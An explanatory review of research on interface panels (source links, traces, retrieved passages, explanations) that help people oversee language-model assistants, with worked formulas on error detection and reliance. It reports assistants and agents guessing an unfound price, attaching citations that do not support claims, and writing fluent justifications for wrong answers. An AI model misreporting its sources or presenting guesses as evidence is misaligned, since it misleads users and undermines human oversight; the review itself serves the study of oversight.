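# Visual interfaces for human oversight of language-model assistants: evidence on inspection, highlighting and drill-down

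## How a person oversees an assistant through a panel, and how success is measured

A language-model assistant is a computer program that answers questions or carries out tasks for a user in ordinary language. Along with their answers, many assistants now display the documents they drew on, the passages that support a statement, or the steps they took. A panel is any part of the interface that shows where an answer came from, how well supported it is, or how the assistant produced it. One purpose of a panel is oversight, in which a person notices, locates, judges and corrects the assistant's errors. It is hard to establish whether a panel serves that purpose, because people may trust the assistant more after seeing the panel, or finish checking sooner, and still miss the same errors. They may also spot an error but fail to correct it.

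In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people whether annual aquarium passes would save money for a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, making four visits in a year. Some assistants would treat this as a search. They turn the question into search terms, pick out short extracts from the documents they find (retrieved passages), and give these to the language model together with the question. The model then writes an answer with citation marks that open the documents. An agent instead operates a web browser or runs code, one action after another, and reports a figure at the end. The family sees a trace of this work, which is an on-screen record of the plan, the actions, short summaries and screenshots.

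Suppose, with invented prices, that a day ticket costs $40 for an adult and $30 for the older child, the toddler gets in free, and a family pass costs $300. Four visits for two adults and both children would cost $440 at the door, so the pass saves $140. But if the assistant guessed the older child's price because it never found it, and the real price is $20, the pass saves only $100. Every citation may open a genuine page and the arithmetic may be sound, yet the answer is wrong because one price was guessed. The agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested did guess the child's price in six of twelve completed attempts, and only three of the six users noticed.

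### The four steps of oversight

To notice the error, someone in the family has to suspect that the $140 is wrong, or at least worth checking. To locate it, they have to trace that doubt to the child's ticket rather than to any of the dozen other things that could be wrong. To judge it, they have to compare the $30 with the aquarium's price page and decide that the page is right. To correct it, they have to enter $20 and make sure the total changes too. The order matters because users cannot steer the agent away from a problem they have not found and defined.

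*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar but broader account of human oversight, defining it as deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when they need to reduce a risk. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the person detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervening then requires a feasible action and someone with the authority and skill to take it. If any step fails, the error remains. If a person managed each of the four steps 80% of the time, and the steps were independent, only 41% of errors would be corrected.

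Panels differ in which step they are meant to help. Source links and retrieved passages help with judging, because they make the evidence easy to reach for someone who already has a claim in mind. They help less with noticing, because a reader who suspects nothing has little reason to open a link. An evidence highlight, which ties part of an answer to the text said to support it, also helps with judging, mainly by making it faster. An uncertainty highlight, which colours the words that the system estimates may be wrong, is meant to help with noticing and locating. Drill-down, which means opening a summary or claim to reach the detail beneath it, helps with locating. For example, the family opens the $440 figure and finds the ticket prices. A trace also lets the user locate things the final answer leaves out, such as a search for the child's price that came back empty. Correction requires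 controls that let the user edit a value, change the plan or restart the work from the faulty step.

### What researchers measure

Trust is how far a person says the assistant can be believed, usually on a questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the output, such as accepting or editing it. The two are only loosely related. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, 2025) point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it. In a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026) note that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to use it.

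Confidence is how sure people are of their final decision. Checking time runs from when they see the output to when they decide. The acceptance rate is the share of all outputs that they accept, and the error detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that they reject. Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right.

Confidence, checking time and error detection do not always improve together. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers and showed them responses from a fictional assistant. When the response was wrong, adding an explanation raised participants' confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale but lowered their error detection rate from 21.8% to 17.2%. Adding source links instead raised confidence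 almost as much, to 5.43, but increased detection to 31.8%. Confidence scores alone would not have shown which addition helped people detect errors. Checking time is also a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. In the final experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a redesigned trace helped people find errors faster, but overall accuracy changed little (72.9% to 77.1%) and people were more confident when they missed an error.

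The acceptance rate can also overstate an assistant's influence, because people may already have held the same view. To account for this, researchers have participants answer first, then show them the assistant's output and let them revise. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which people change their answer after seeing the advice. It isolates influence, but it counts a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, therefore kept only the cases where person and assistant disagreed, and divided the rate at which people followed helpful advice by the rate at which they followed unhelpful advice. A ratio of 1 means people followed both equally often. In their experiment with 400 people, three interventions meant to curb overreliance mostly reduced reliance on good and bad advice alike.

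All of this suits a single verdict better than a long answer. A user may keep an assistant's outline, delete one paragraph and rewrite a figure, and an accept-or-reject score doesn't describe those edits well. For such cases, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the text the user changed, recording whether users click on sources, and running controlled studies with planted errors.

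### Overall accuracy and the break-even point

Let *p* be the share of the assistant's answers that are right. A person who accepts or rejects each answer then scores:

overall accuracy = *p* × (accuracy on right answers) + (1 − *p*) × (error detection rate)

Accuracy on right answers is the share of right answers that the person accepts. A person can get a high overall score without catching any errors. For example, if an assistant is right 90% of the time and the person accepts everything, accuracy on right answers is 100%, the error detection rate is zero, and the overall score is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%.

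The score from blind acceptance is also hard to beat. Someone who catches every error from this assistant still does worse than blind acceptance if they wrongly reject more than one right answer in nine. At high values of *p*, overall accuracy is therefore a very poor measure of oversight, and a study that reports it without the two rates behind it omits the information an overseer most needs.

The formula also shows when a feature with mixed effects pays off. Suppose that a panel raises accuracy on right answers by *g* percentage points and lowers the error detection rate by *h* points. Overall accuracy changes by *pg* − (1 − *p*)*h*. This is positive when *pg* > (1 − *p*)*h*, which rearranges to:

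*p* > *h* / (*g* + *h*)

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations without sources raised accuracy on right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, so *g* is 11.0, and lowered detection by 4.6 points. The break-even point is 4.6 / 15.6, or about 29%. If the assistant is right more often than that, these explanations raise overall accuracy even though they make errors harder to catch. The table applies the formula to all four versions of the response, for assistants that are right 50% and 90% of the time.

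| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy at *p* = 50% | Overall accuracy at *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

The ranking depends on *p*. Sources alone rank first when half the answers are wrong. When 90% of the answers are correct, sources alone rank below explanations alone, although people with sources caught nearly twice as many errors. Every figure in the last column is below the 90% that people would score by accepting every answer.

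The formula treats a missed error and a wrongly rejected right answer as equally bad, which may suit a quiz but not a drug dose. If a missed error is *k* times as bad, the condition becomes *pg* > *k*(1 − *p*)*h*. With the explanation figures above and *p* at 90%, the explanations no longer give a net benefit once a missed error is about 22 times as bad as a false rejection.

The formula also counts rejecting a wrong answer as success. That is fair when there are two options, since ruling out one leaves the other. But a family that rejects the $140 still has no figure for its savings. Bo and colleagues used some law-school admission questions with five options, and calculated that even perfect choices between a person's first answer and the assistant's would have yielded only 62.1% accuracy, because both were wrong in the remaining cases. For open tasks, a study has to report how often people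 correct errors separately from how often they detect them.

### Telling right from wrong, or merely accepting more

A panel may change how often people accept answers by making wrong answers look more suspicious than right ones, which helps people tell them apart. Or it may only change how suspicious an answer must look before people reject it, so that they accept more answers, for example, without getting better at telling right from wrong. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, calls the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones sensitivity, and the threshold for rejecting an answer the criterion, or bias. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied this framework to people who oversee AI.

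The standard formulas use the share of wrong answers that a person rejects, *H*, and the share of right answers that the person rejects, *F*. Sensitivity is *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*), and the criterion is *c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)], where *Z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A *d′* of zero means that the person rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate. With the rates defined this way, a higher *c* means that the person is more inclined to accept answers.

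The averages from Kim and colleagues show both kinds of change. With the answer alone, people accepted 67.2% of right answers and 78.2% of wrong ones, so their sensitivity (*d′*) was worse than chance, at about −0.33. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, which presumably made the wrong answers sound more natural. Explanations mostly made people readier to accept answers. Acceptance rose to 78.2% for right answers and 82.8% for wrong ones, and the criterion rose from 0.61 to 0.86, while sensitivity stayed below zero at −0.17. Sources made people somewhat better at telling right from wrong. They accepted 73.4% of right answers and 68.2% of wrong ones, which raised sensitivity to 0.15 and barely changed the criterion. The sensitivity and criterion values are rough because they come from group averages, not individual records, but the contrast between explanations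 and sources is clear enough.

Bias can also shift with no visible effect on accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people decided whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Those who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence before they said yes than those who had no AI help, which changed the kind of mistakes they made. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups.

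People sometimes make more accurate judgements when they accept more AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which people received advice from AI systems that were right 77% of the time. When the AI was right and disagreed with a person's first judgement, people took its advice in only 34% of cases. In one dataset, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so accepting more advice would have raised accuracy even if people got no better at telling good advice from bad. But accepting all of the advice would achieve nothing as oversight, because it would give no protection against the 13% of reviews the AI got wrong.

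An overseer who rejects everything catches every error, so an error detection rate means little until one knows how many correct answers the same overseer rejected. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of people to oversee restaurant recommendations. The models caught at least 99% of the planted errors whatever trace they saw. But as the traces grew more detailed, the model most prone to reject went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to 96%. People may well react differently to a long trace, but their detection rates also need to be read alongside how many correct answers they reject.

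Comparing criterion values across papers takes care because papers can define a hit differently. Chen and colleagues count rejecting flawed work as a hit, so a lower *c* means a person is more willing to reject. Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as a hit, so a lower *c* means a person is more willing to accept.

### How to read a study of panels

Participants were lay people or online crowd workers in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, often working on tasks outside their expertise, with an average of about 309 people per study. Such samples are large enough to detect modest effects, but a crowd worker has less at stake than a lawyer checking a brief. Studies with more realistic tasks tend to be small. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested 12 employees of one technology firm in their final experiment, which was too few to rule out a real gain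 or loss in accuracy.

The source of the errors matters just as much. Kim and colleagues created theirs by asking ChatGPT to explain why the incorrect answer was correct, which gives tight control and produces a fluent argument for a false answer. Chen and colleagues always kept on screen the evidence that exposed the error, so their result does not carry over to the guessed ticket price, where such evidence is missing. About a third of the experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis simulated the AI entirely.

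Most experiments also include errors far more often than a user would meet them in daily life, because rare errors yield little data. In Kim's, Bo's and Grunde-McLaughlin's experiments, half the answers were wrong. Putting a realistic *p* into the accuracy formula, as the table above does, assumes that people behave the same when errors are rare, which they probably don't. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring, so detection rates from a short session full of errors are likely to be higher than in everyday use.

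A study becomes dated when newer models replace the one that wrote its answers. Kim and Bo both used GPT-4o, and Grunde-McLaughlin used GPT-5. The models that have since replaced them may make fewer mistakes, and those mistakes may be harder to see. It also matters who made the panel. The researchers wrote the annotations in the redesigned trace themselves, so the experiment tested a better panel than software might produce on its own.

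The measured benefit of a design also depends on the interface it is compared with. Kim and colleagues compared sources and explanations with a bare answer, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared their design with an existing interface that included the full trace and screenshots, and let participants use the web freely in both conditions. Some participants redid the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the two designs.

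## Source links: what they do to trust and to checking

A source link is a citation mark or web address in an answer that opens a document, so that a reader can compare a claim with its supposed evidence. However, the document often does not support the claim, and readers often do not open it.

### How a citation gets attached to a sentence

In the usual design, the assistant's software gives each document it finds an identifier, then passes the documents to the language model with instructions for citing them. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of how the presentation of documents affects which ones a search assistant cites, reproduces one set of these instructions. They require the model to mark factual claims with a source's identifier and to use only identifiers that the search returned. The model writes the identifier like any other word in its text, and the software turns it into a link.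 The rule about identifiers discourages invented documents, but no step in this basic design compares the finished sentence with the cited page.

Other systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. Their links point to text that might support the answer, but the answer may not have come from that text.

Either way, a genuine link can fail to support the claim it is attached to. Suppose the assistant in the aquarium example writes that tickets cost $40 for adults and $30 for children, and cites the aquarium's price page. If the page lists only the adult price, the link opens and the page is on topic, but nothing on it supports the children's price.

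Research agents search many times and write long reports, so their citations can go wrong in more places. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source systems in which some agents condense web pages, others write notes from the condensed text, and an orchestrator assembles the report. It compared sampled sentences with the material each agent had received and found four kinds of mistake: an agent may write something its material doesn't support, rely on a note that never had a citation, omit a citation that a sentence needs, or carry over only some of the citations required.

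Agents that condensed a single document made mistakes in about 1% to 15% of the sampled sentences. The three orchestrators made them in 17%, 31% and 93%. In one system, Nvidia's AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of those were unsupported statements. The rest were citation mistakes, where the evidence existed but the sentence's citations did not lead the reader to all of it. A language model classified the sentences and agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 test sentences, so the percentages are approximate.

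### How often the cited page supports the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 models as research agents and tested whether each cited link opened, whether the page was on the claim's topic, and whether it supported the claim. A language model judged topic and support. Among the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported the claim. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, every link opened and 94% of pages were on topic, but only 48% of citations supported the claim.

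When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the support rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The links still opened and the pages were still on topic, so a reader who checked only for working links and relevant pages would not have noticed the decline.

The scoring was strict. A citation failed if the judge was uncertain. A citation at the end of a passage was also treated as covering every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover.

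Google's AI Overviews, the short summaries above its search results, do better when judged claim by claim. Xu and Iqbal (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split them into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0%. Oumi, an AI start-up, judged whole answers instead and found that 56% of the correct ones linked to pages that did not fully support them, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The figure was 37% with an earlier Google model, although that model's answers were less accurate.

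These results are compatible because an answer usually contains several claims. If each claim has an 11% chance of lacking support, independently of the others, an answer with seven claims has a 1 − 0.89⁷ = 56% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. A user who opens one citation in such an answer will probably find that it supports its claim and learn little about the other six claims.

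By Oumi's figure, a reader who rejected every answer whose links did not fully support it would have rejected more than half of the correct ones.

Audits from 2025 found problems on a similar scale. *DeepTRACE* (2025), from Salesforce AI Research, found citation accuracy of between 40% and 80% across AI search engines and research agents. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news and found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers, as reported in MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier human evaluation by Liu and colleagues, who found that popular AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and unsupported statements.

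### What citations do to trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether citations have to be relevant to increase trust. In March 2024, 303 online participants each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and received answers of up to three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no citations, one or five. Of those shown citations, some got search results that matched the answer, and others got citations drawn at random from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

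Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not significant. After adjusting for demographics, relevant citations added 0.39 points to trust and random ones about 0.13.

The study's conclusion that even random citations raise trust is based on a gain of 0.13 points, which is weak evidence. The two estimates behind that gain had standard errors of about 0.09 each, so it could be chance. The analysis also treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

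The website's citation display is a better reason to think that relevance mattered little. Participants saw only a number unless they moved the mouse over it to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. In the rest, random and relevant citations looked the same. Hovering can't easily account for the whole gap between the relevant and random groups, so part of it may reflect chance differences between the people in them.

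Ding and colleagues counted hovering over a citation as checking it, and found that trust was lower when participants had done so. They explain this as doubt leading to checking, drawing on a philosophical account of trust as "anti-monitoring", in which trusting someone means not supervising them. But the address that participants saw might have lowered their trust, or a difficult question might have caused both the doubt and the check. Participants rated their trust after they'd had the chance to hover, so the order of events doesn't show which explanation is right.

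After people checked a citation, their trust in later answers did not change significantly, even when the citation was random. This is evidence against a lasting loss of trust in the assistant, but checking could still have lowered their rating of the answer they checked.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that trust and checking influence each other. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer, and gave lower ratings when they had opened a source. The gap was 0.25 points on a seven-point scale for right answers (5.04 against 5.29) and 0.79 for wrong ones (4.08 against 4.87). They opened sources about equally often for right and wrong answers, so they do not seem to have identified the wrong ones beforehand. Doubt before opening a source could explain a similar gap for both, but the larger gap for wrong answers probably came from what people read in the sources.

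In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) compared sources with statements of the assistant's confidence. They interviewed 8 people, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, and ran an experiment with 5,151 more. Each participant in the experiment studied a screenshot of one exchange about plant care, a physics calculation or a drug dose. The answer, which was either right or wrong, appeared with no indicator, with one of three confidence displays, with source icons, or with source icons and a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

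The effects were small. Participants trusted answers with source icons or a simple confidence label more than answers with a confidence percentage, by at most about 0.16 and 0.13 standard deviations, but neither the icons nor the label differed significantly from showing no indicator. The gain from one citation in Ding's experiment was also about a sixth of a standard deviation.

Participants in the Warren experiment were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a five-point scale for accuracy, they rated right answers 3.78 and wrong answers 3.63. Those who saw a confidence indicator gave answers marked high-confidence an average of 3.77 and answers marked low-confidence 3.62, although the researchers had paired both levels with right and wrong answers alike. The indicator therefore affected perceived accuracy about as much as whether the answer was right.

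Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust, while the answer's correctness made a difference of almost two standard deviations. Outside an experiment nobody reveals the correct answer, so the ratings from before the reveal are closer to everyday use. A greater limitation is that participants saw screenshots, which have no working links, so the experiment measured the impression that source icons make, not what people do with sources they can open.

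### What people gain by opening a link

Kim and colleagues gave people working links. They registered their design and analysis in advance. Each participant saw all four versions of the response (the answer alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both), once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The researchers told participants they could open the links but asked them not to search the web themselves. All the links were real and relevant, so the study tested only the effect of good sources.

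Links alone improved decisions on both right and wrong answers, although the 6-point rise in acceptance of right answers was not significant by itself. The effect of links differed significantly between right and wrong answers. Links also added about 11 seconds to the time participants spent on right answers and 30 to the time they spent on wrong ones. Some participants probably spent the extra time resolving a conflict between the answer and the linked page.

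Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so participants could spot a problem without opening a source link. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, compared with 16.7% of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not planted these contradictions, so the three questions may also have been easier for other reasons.

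Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. Overall, participants opened at least one link in 318 of 1,232 cases (26%). The table compares the outcomes, combining responses with and without explanations.

| What participants saw and did | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No links shown | 72.7% | 19.5% |
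| Links shown, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Links shown, at least one opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

People who opened a link caught more errors, but they still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. Because participants chose whether to click, those who did may have been more careful to begin with, which could explain some of the difference. Participants opened links about as often for right answers as for wrong ones, so errors did not prompt more checking.

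Records of everyday conversations give a broader but less detailed picture. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges, each consisting of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. Most of the assistants were chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The paper classed 368,644 of the exchanges as qualifying, meaning that the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could check.

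Software flagged appeals to research, reports or experts in 31.9% of these answers, but only 1.33% contained a web address. In a small manual audit, only about two thirds of the flagged phrases were real appeals to authority, which would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%, still far above the share with a preserved link. The records also leave out some links that users may have seen, so the 1.33% may be too low. In the Perplexity conversations, 39.8% of the answers with citation-like wording had no source left in the record.

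Users visibly questioned the answer in 28.7% of the qualifying exchanges, either by checking it (for example, asking for a source) or by challenging it (disputing it or offering a correction). The records do not include clicks or searches elsewhere, so a user who opened three sources and was convinced would count as accepting the answer without question. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is relying on the system that made the claim to check it.

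The questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five qualifying exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than help with writing (5.2%).

Self-reports suggest much more checking than click rates do. Of the 1,000 respondents to the survey by Warren and colleagues, 947 said that they verified answers some but not all of the time, 14 said that they always did, and 39 said that they never did. This is consistent with the low click rates, since a person who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully claim to verify answers some of the time.

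### Why people skip links

Skipping a link can be a reasonable decision. Let *q* be the chance, in the user's estimation, that the answer is wrong. Let *d* be the chance that opening the link would expose the error in time to act on it, *L* the loss from acting on the wrong answer, and *c* the cost of checking in time and effort. Checking is worthwhile when the expected loss avoided exceeds the effort:

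*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

In the aquarium example, the $300 pass saves money whether the child's ticket is $30 or $20. If the family only wants to know whether to buy the pass, the wrong ticket price costs them nothing, so *L* is zero. If the pass instead costs $420, it saves $20 over four visits at the guessed price of $30 but loses $20 at the real price of $20. If the family thinks there is a 10% chance of this error and a 50% chance that checking the link would reveal it, checking saves them 0.1 × 0.5 × $20 = $1 on average. Three minutes of reading would cancel out that saving for someone who values their time at $20 an hour.

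In the study by Kim and colleagues, people who opened a link spent about a minute longer on the question and rejected 12.8 percentage points more of the wrong answers. If clicking caused the whole difference, a user would have to check about 16 answers to catch one extra error when half the answers are wrong, and about 78 answers, or 80 minutes of extra work, when only one in ten is wrong. This rough estimate leaves out any benefit from accepting more right answers, but it shows why checking every answer becomes less attractive as assistants improve.

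People make this decision using their own estimate of *q*, which may be far too low. A citation reduces *c* by making the answer easier to check. But if it also makes the answer seem more trustworthy, as in Ding's experiment, it lowers their estimate of *q*, so adding links can leave people no more inclined to check. Poor citations reduce *d*, because a reader who opens a page and finds nothing about the claim has made the effort to check without learning whether the claim is true.

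Higher stakes increase *L*, and 38.9% of Warren's survey respondents said an important or high-stakes subject led them to double-check. Effort also matters, and one interviewee said she would probably not check a source when in a rush, because of the "extra work".

Before opening a link, a user also has to guess what is behind it. Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, who developed information foraging theory in the 1990s, compared people looking for information to animals looking for food. They used the term "information scent" for the cues, such as a title or web address, that people use to estimate whether a page is worth the effort. A bare number has almost no scent, a page title has more, and a quoted sentence has more still. Several of Warren's interviewees preferred excerpts because they could see which part of the source the assistant had used without searching the page.

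Ding's participants saw source links as bare numbers and hovered over them for 10% of answers, while Kim's saw full web addresses and opened at least one in 26% of cases. That fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because the tasks also differed. Kim's participants were trying to answer a question correctly, while Ding's only had to give a rating.

Scent can also mislead, because a title or address mostly indicates a page's topic, and the audit by Onweller and colleagues found that cited pages are usually on topic even when they don't support the claim. The family would see a link to the aquarium's own price page and reasonably expect it to list the child's price. To learn that it doesn't, they would need to see the relevant text, either beside the answer or unfolded from the citation.

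## Showing the source text beside the answer

Many readers skip links, partly because they can't tell what is behind them. A panel can remove that obstacle by showing evidence next to the answer, such as the whole document, a few retrieved passages, or a model-written explanation of why the answer is right or wrong. The family in the aquarium example might see the full visitor guide, two paragraphs about tickets, or a sentence saying the answer is right because the guide lists a child's price of $30. The guide contains everything but takes longest to read. The paragraphs are quicker to read, but the software may have picked the wrong ones. The sentence is quickest, but the family would have to trust the model's description of the guide.

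### How software picks the passages

A common method called BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with a query. The software cuts a document into passages, usually paragraphs, and scores each one. A shared word adds more to the score if few other passages contain it, so in an aquarium's guide "toddler" counts for more than "aquarium". Repeating a word raises the score, but by less each time. Long passages lose some credit, because they would otherwise score well just by containing more words. The score is a sum over the words in the query:

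score = sum of *w* × *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *bL*))

Here *w* is the word's rarity weight, *f* is the number of times it appears in the passage, and *L* is the passage's length divided by the average length. The settings *k* and *b* are often about 1.2 and 0.75. In a passage of average length, a word adds 1 × *w* if it appears once, 1.38 × *w* if it appears twice, and only 1.96 × *w* if it appears ten times.

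BM25 scores passages by the words they share with the query, so in a search for "child ticket price", a line reading "Ages 3 to 12: $20" would score zero. Other systems convert the query and the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compare those. These systems also miss evidence. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, used one to find ten Wikipedia paragraphs for each of 200 claims. The ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims.

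The passage on the screen may also differ from what the assistant read. Search engines return a short snippet with each result, and models often answer from the snippet without opening the page. When *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on identical search results, the share of cases in which they opened no page ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%. Answers based on snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. If a panel fetches its passage from the live page, the reader may see text that contradicts the answer. This helps the reader catch the error but misrepresents how the assistant reached its answer.

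### Documents, passages and explanations compared

In a 2026 experiment, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared all three kinds of support. They recruited 162 American adults and told them that an AI system had extracted facts from popular-science articles, such as where a study took place, what threatened an animal and what the main finding was. Each person judged 15 answers, five from each of three articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong.

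One group of 54 could open the full article as a PDF and search it. Another 54 saw a few paragraphs that BM25 had selected. The remaining 54 saw a language model's explanation, which the instructions said came from "a different AI" that would check the answer. The second and third groups could not open the article.

The researchers discarded articles for which participants had not opened enough of the supporting material, and replaced participants who repeatedly skipped it. The results therefore describe only people who look at the evidence.

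People took an average of 45.8 seconds to reach a correct judgement with the document, 33.0 with passages and 25.4 with explanations. Overall accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8% respectively, and the differences were not significant. Confidence was almost identical, at 4.1 or 4.2 on a five-point scale. On these measures, explanations cut checking time by almost half with little effect on accuracy or confidence.

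The acceptance rates were much further apart. People accepted 71.5% of the answers with the document, 64.7% with passages and 86.5% with explanations, although only about 70% were right. Together, accuracy and acceptance reveal how many errors each group caught. Assume that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, and let *a* be the share of right answers that people accepted and *d* the error detection rate. Then:

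accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3*d*

acceptance = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *d*)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 0.3(2*d* − 1), so:

*d* = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

This gives 0.5 + (0.857 − 0.715) / 0.6, or about 74%, for the document. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation, not from the researchers.

| Support | Seconds per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted (derived) | Wrong answers rejected (derived) |
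|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 91% | 74% |
| Retrieved passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 84% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 98% | 41% |

In the researchers' own analysis of the wrong answers, people with explanations did significantly worse than people with the document or with passages, which supports the main contrast. The seven-point gap between passages and the document is less certain.

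The two groups had similar overall accuracy but made different kinds of mistakes. If 30 out of 100 answers were wrong, people shown passages would reject about 11 right answers and miss 6 wrong ones. People shown explanations would reject only one right answer but miss 18 wrong ones.

In signal detection terms, the derived rates imply similar sensitivity in all three groups, with a *d′* of about 1.97 for the document, 1.87 for passages and 1.83 for explanations. The criterion differed more, at 0.35 for the document, 0.07 for passages and 1.15 for explanations. The explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

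By the break-even formula, people are more accurate overall with explanations than with passages when the assistant is right more than about 74% of the time. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would score 92% with explanations and 84% with passages. Even then, passages would be the better choice if missing an error were more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right answer.

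Explanations also raised trust in the AI system that had extracted the answers, to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 with the document and 4.3 with passages. Yet people trusted the explanations themselves no more than they trusted the document or the passages. The researchers suggest that people who accepted more answers concluded that the system was accurate, and that this trust may have made them less critical.

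The type of support mattered most for complex answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats or a summary of the main finding. For these, people were significantly more accurate with the document than with explanations. They also tended to be more accurate with the document than with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For simple answers, such as a location, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers had not planned to analyze accuracy by answer type, so this analysis needs repeating.

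Showing passages made people too cautious. They accepted significantly fewer than 70% of the answers overall, and fewer of the complex answers than people shown the full document. This is probably because a few paragraphs did not contain everything a complex answer relied on, and people rejected what they could not confirm. If BM25 found the aquarium's adult price but missed the line about children, the family might reject a correct total. A button that opens the full document at the passage would let them check, but the experiment allowed only one form of support at a time.

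The participants were also members of the public with no stake in the quality of the data. Professional data curators know how scientific articles are organised and might rely less on an explanation. The explanations in this experiment recommended a decision, so the results may not apply to explanations that only present evidence.

### Showing explanations and evidence together

Si and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023 with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. They asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Accuracy was 59% with no help, 73% with retrieved passages and 74% with an explanation from ChatGPT. People spent about 1 minute per claim with explanations and 2.5 minutes with passages. But when ChatGPT's explanation gave the wrong verdict, people who saw it were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those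 who saw passages and 49% for those who had no help.

The researchers tried two remedies. One showed people ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side. This raised accuracy to 56% where the one-sided explanation had been wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where that explanation had been right. ChatGPT could write a persuasive case for either side, so people had to work out which was true.

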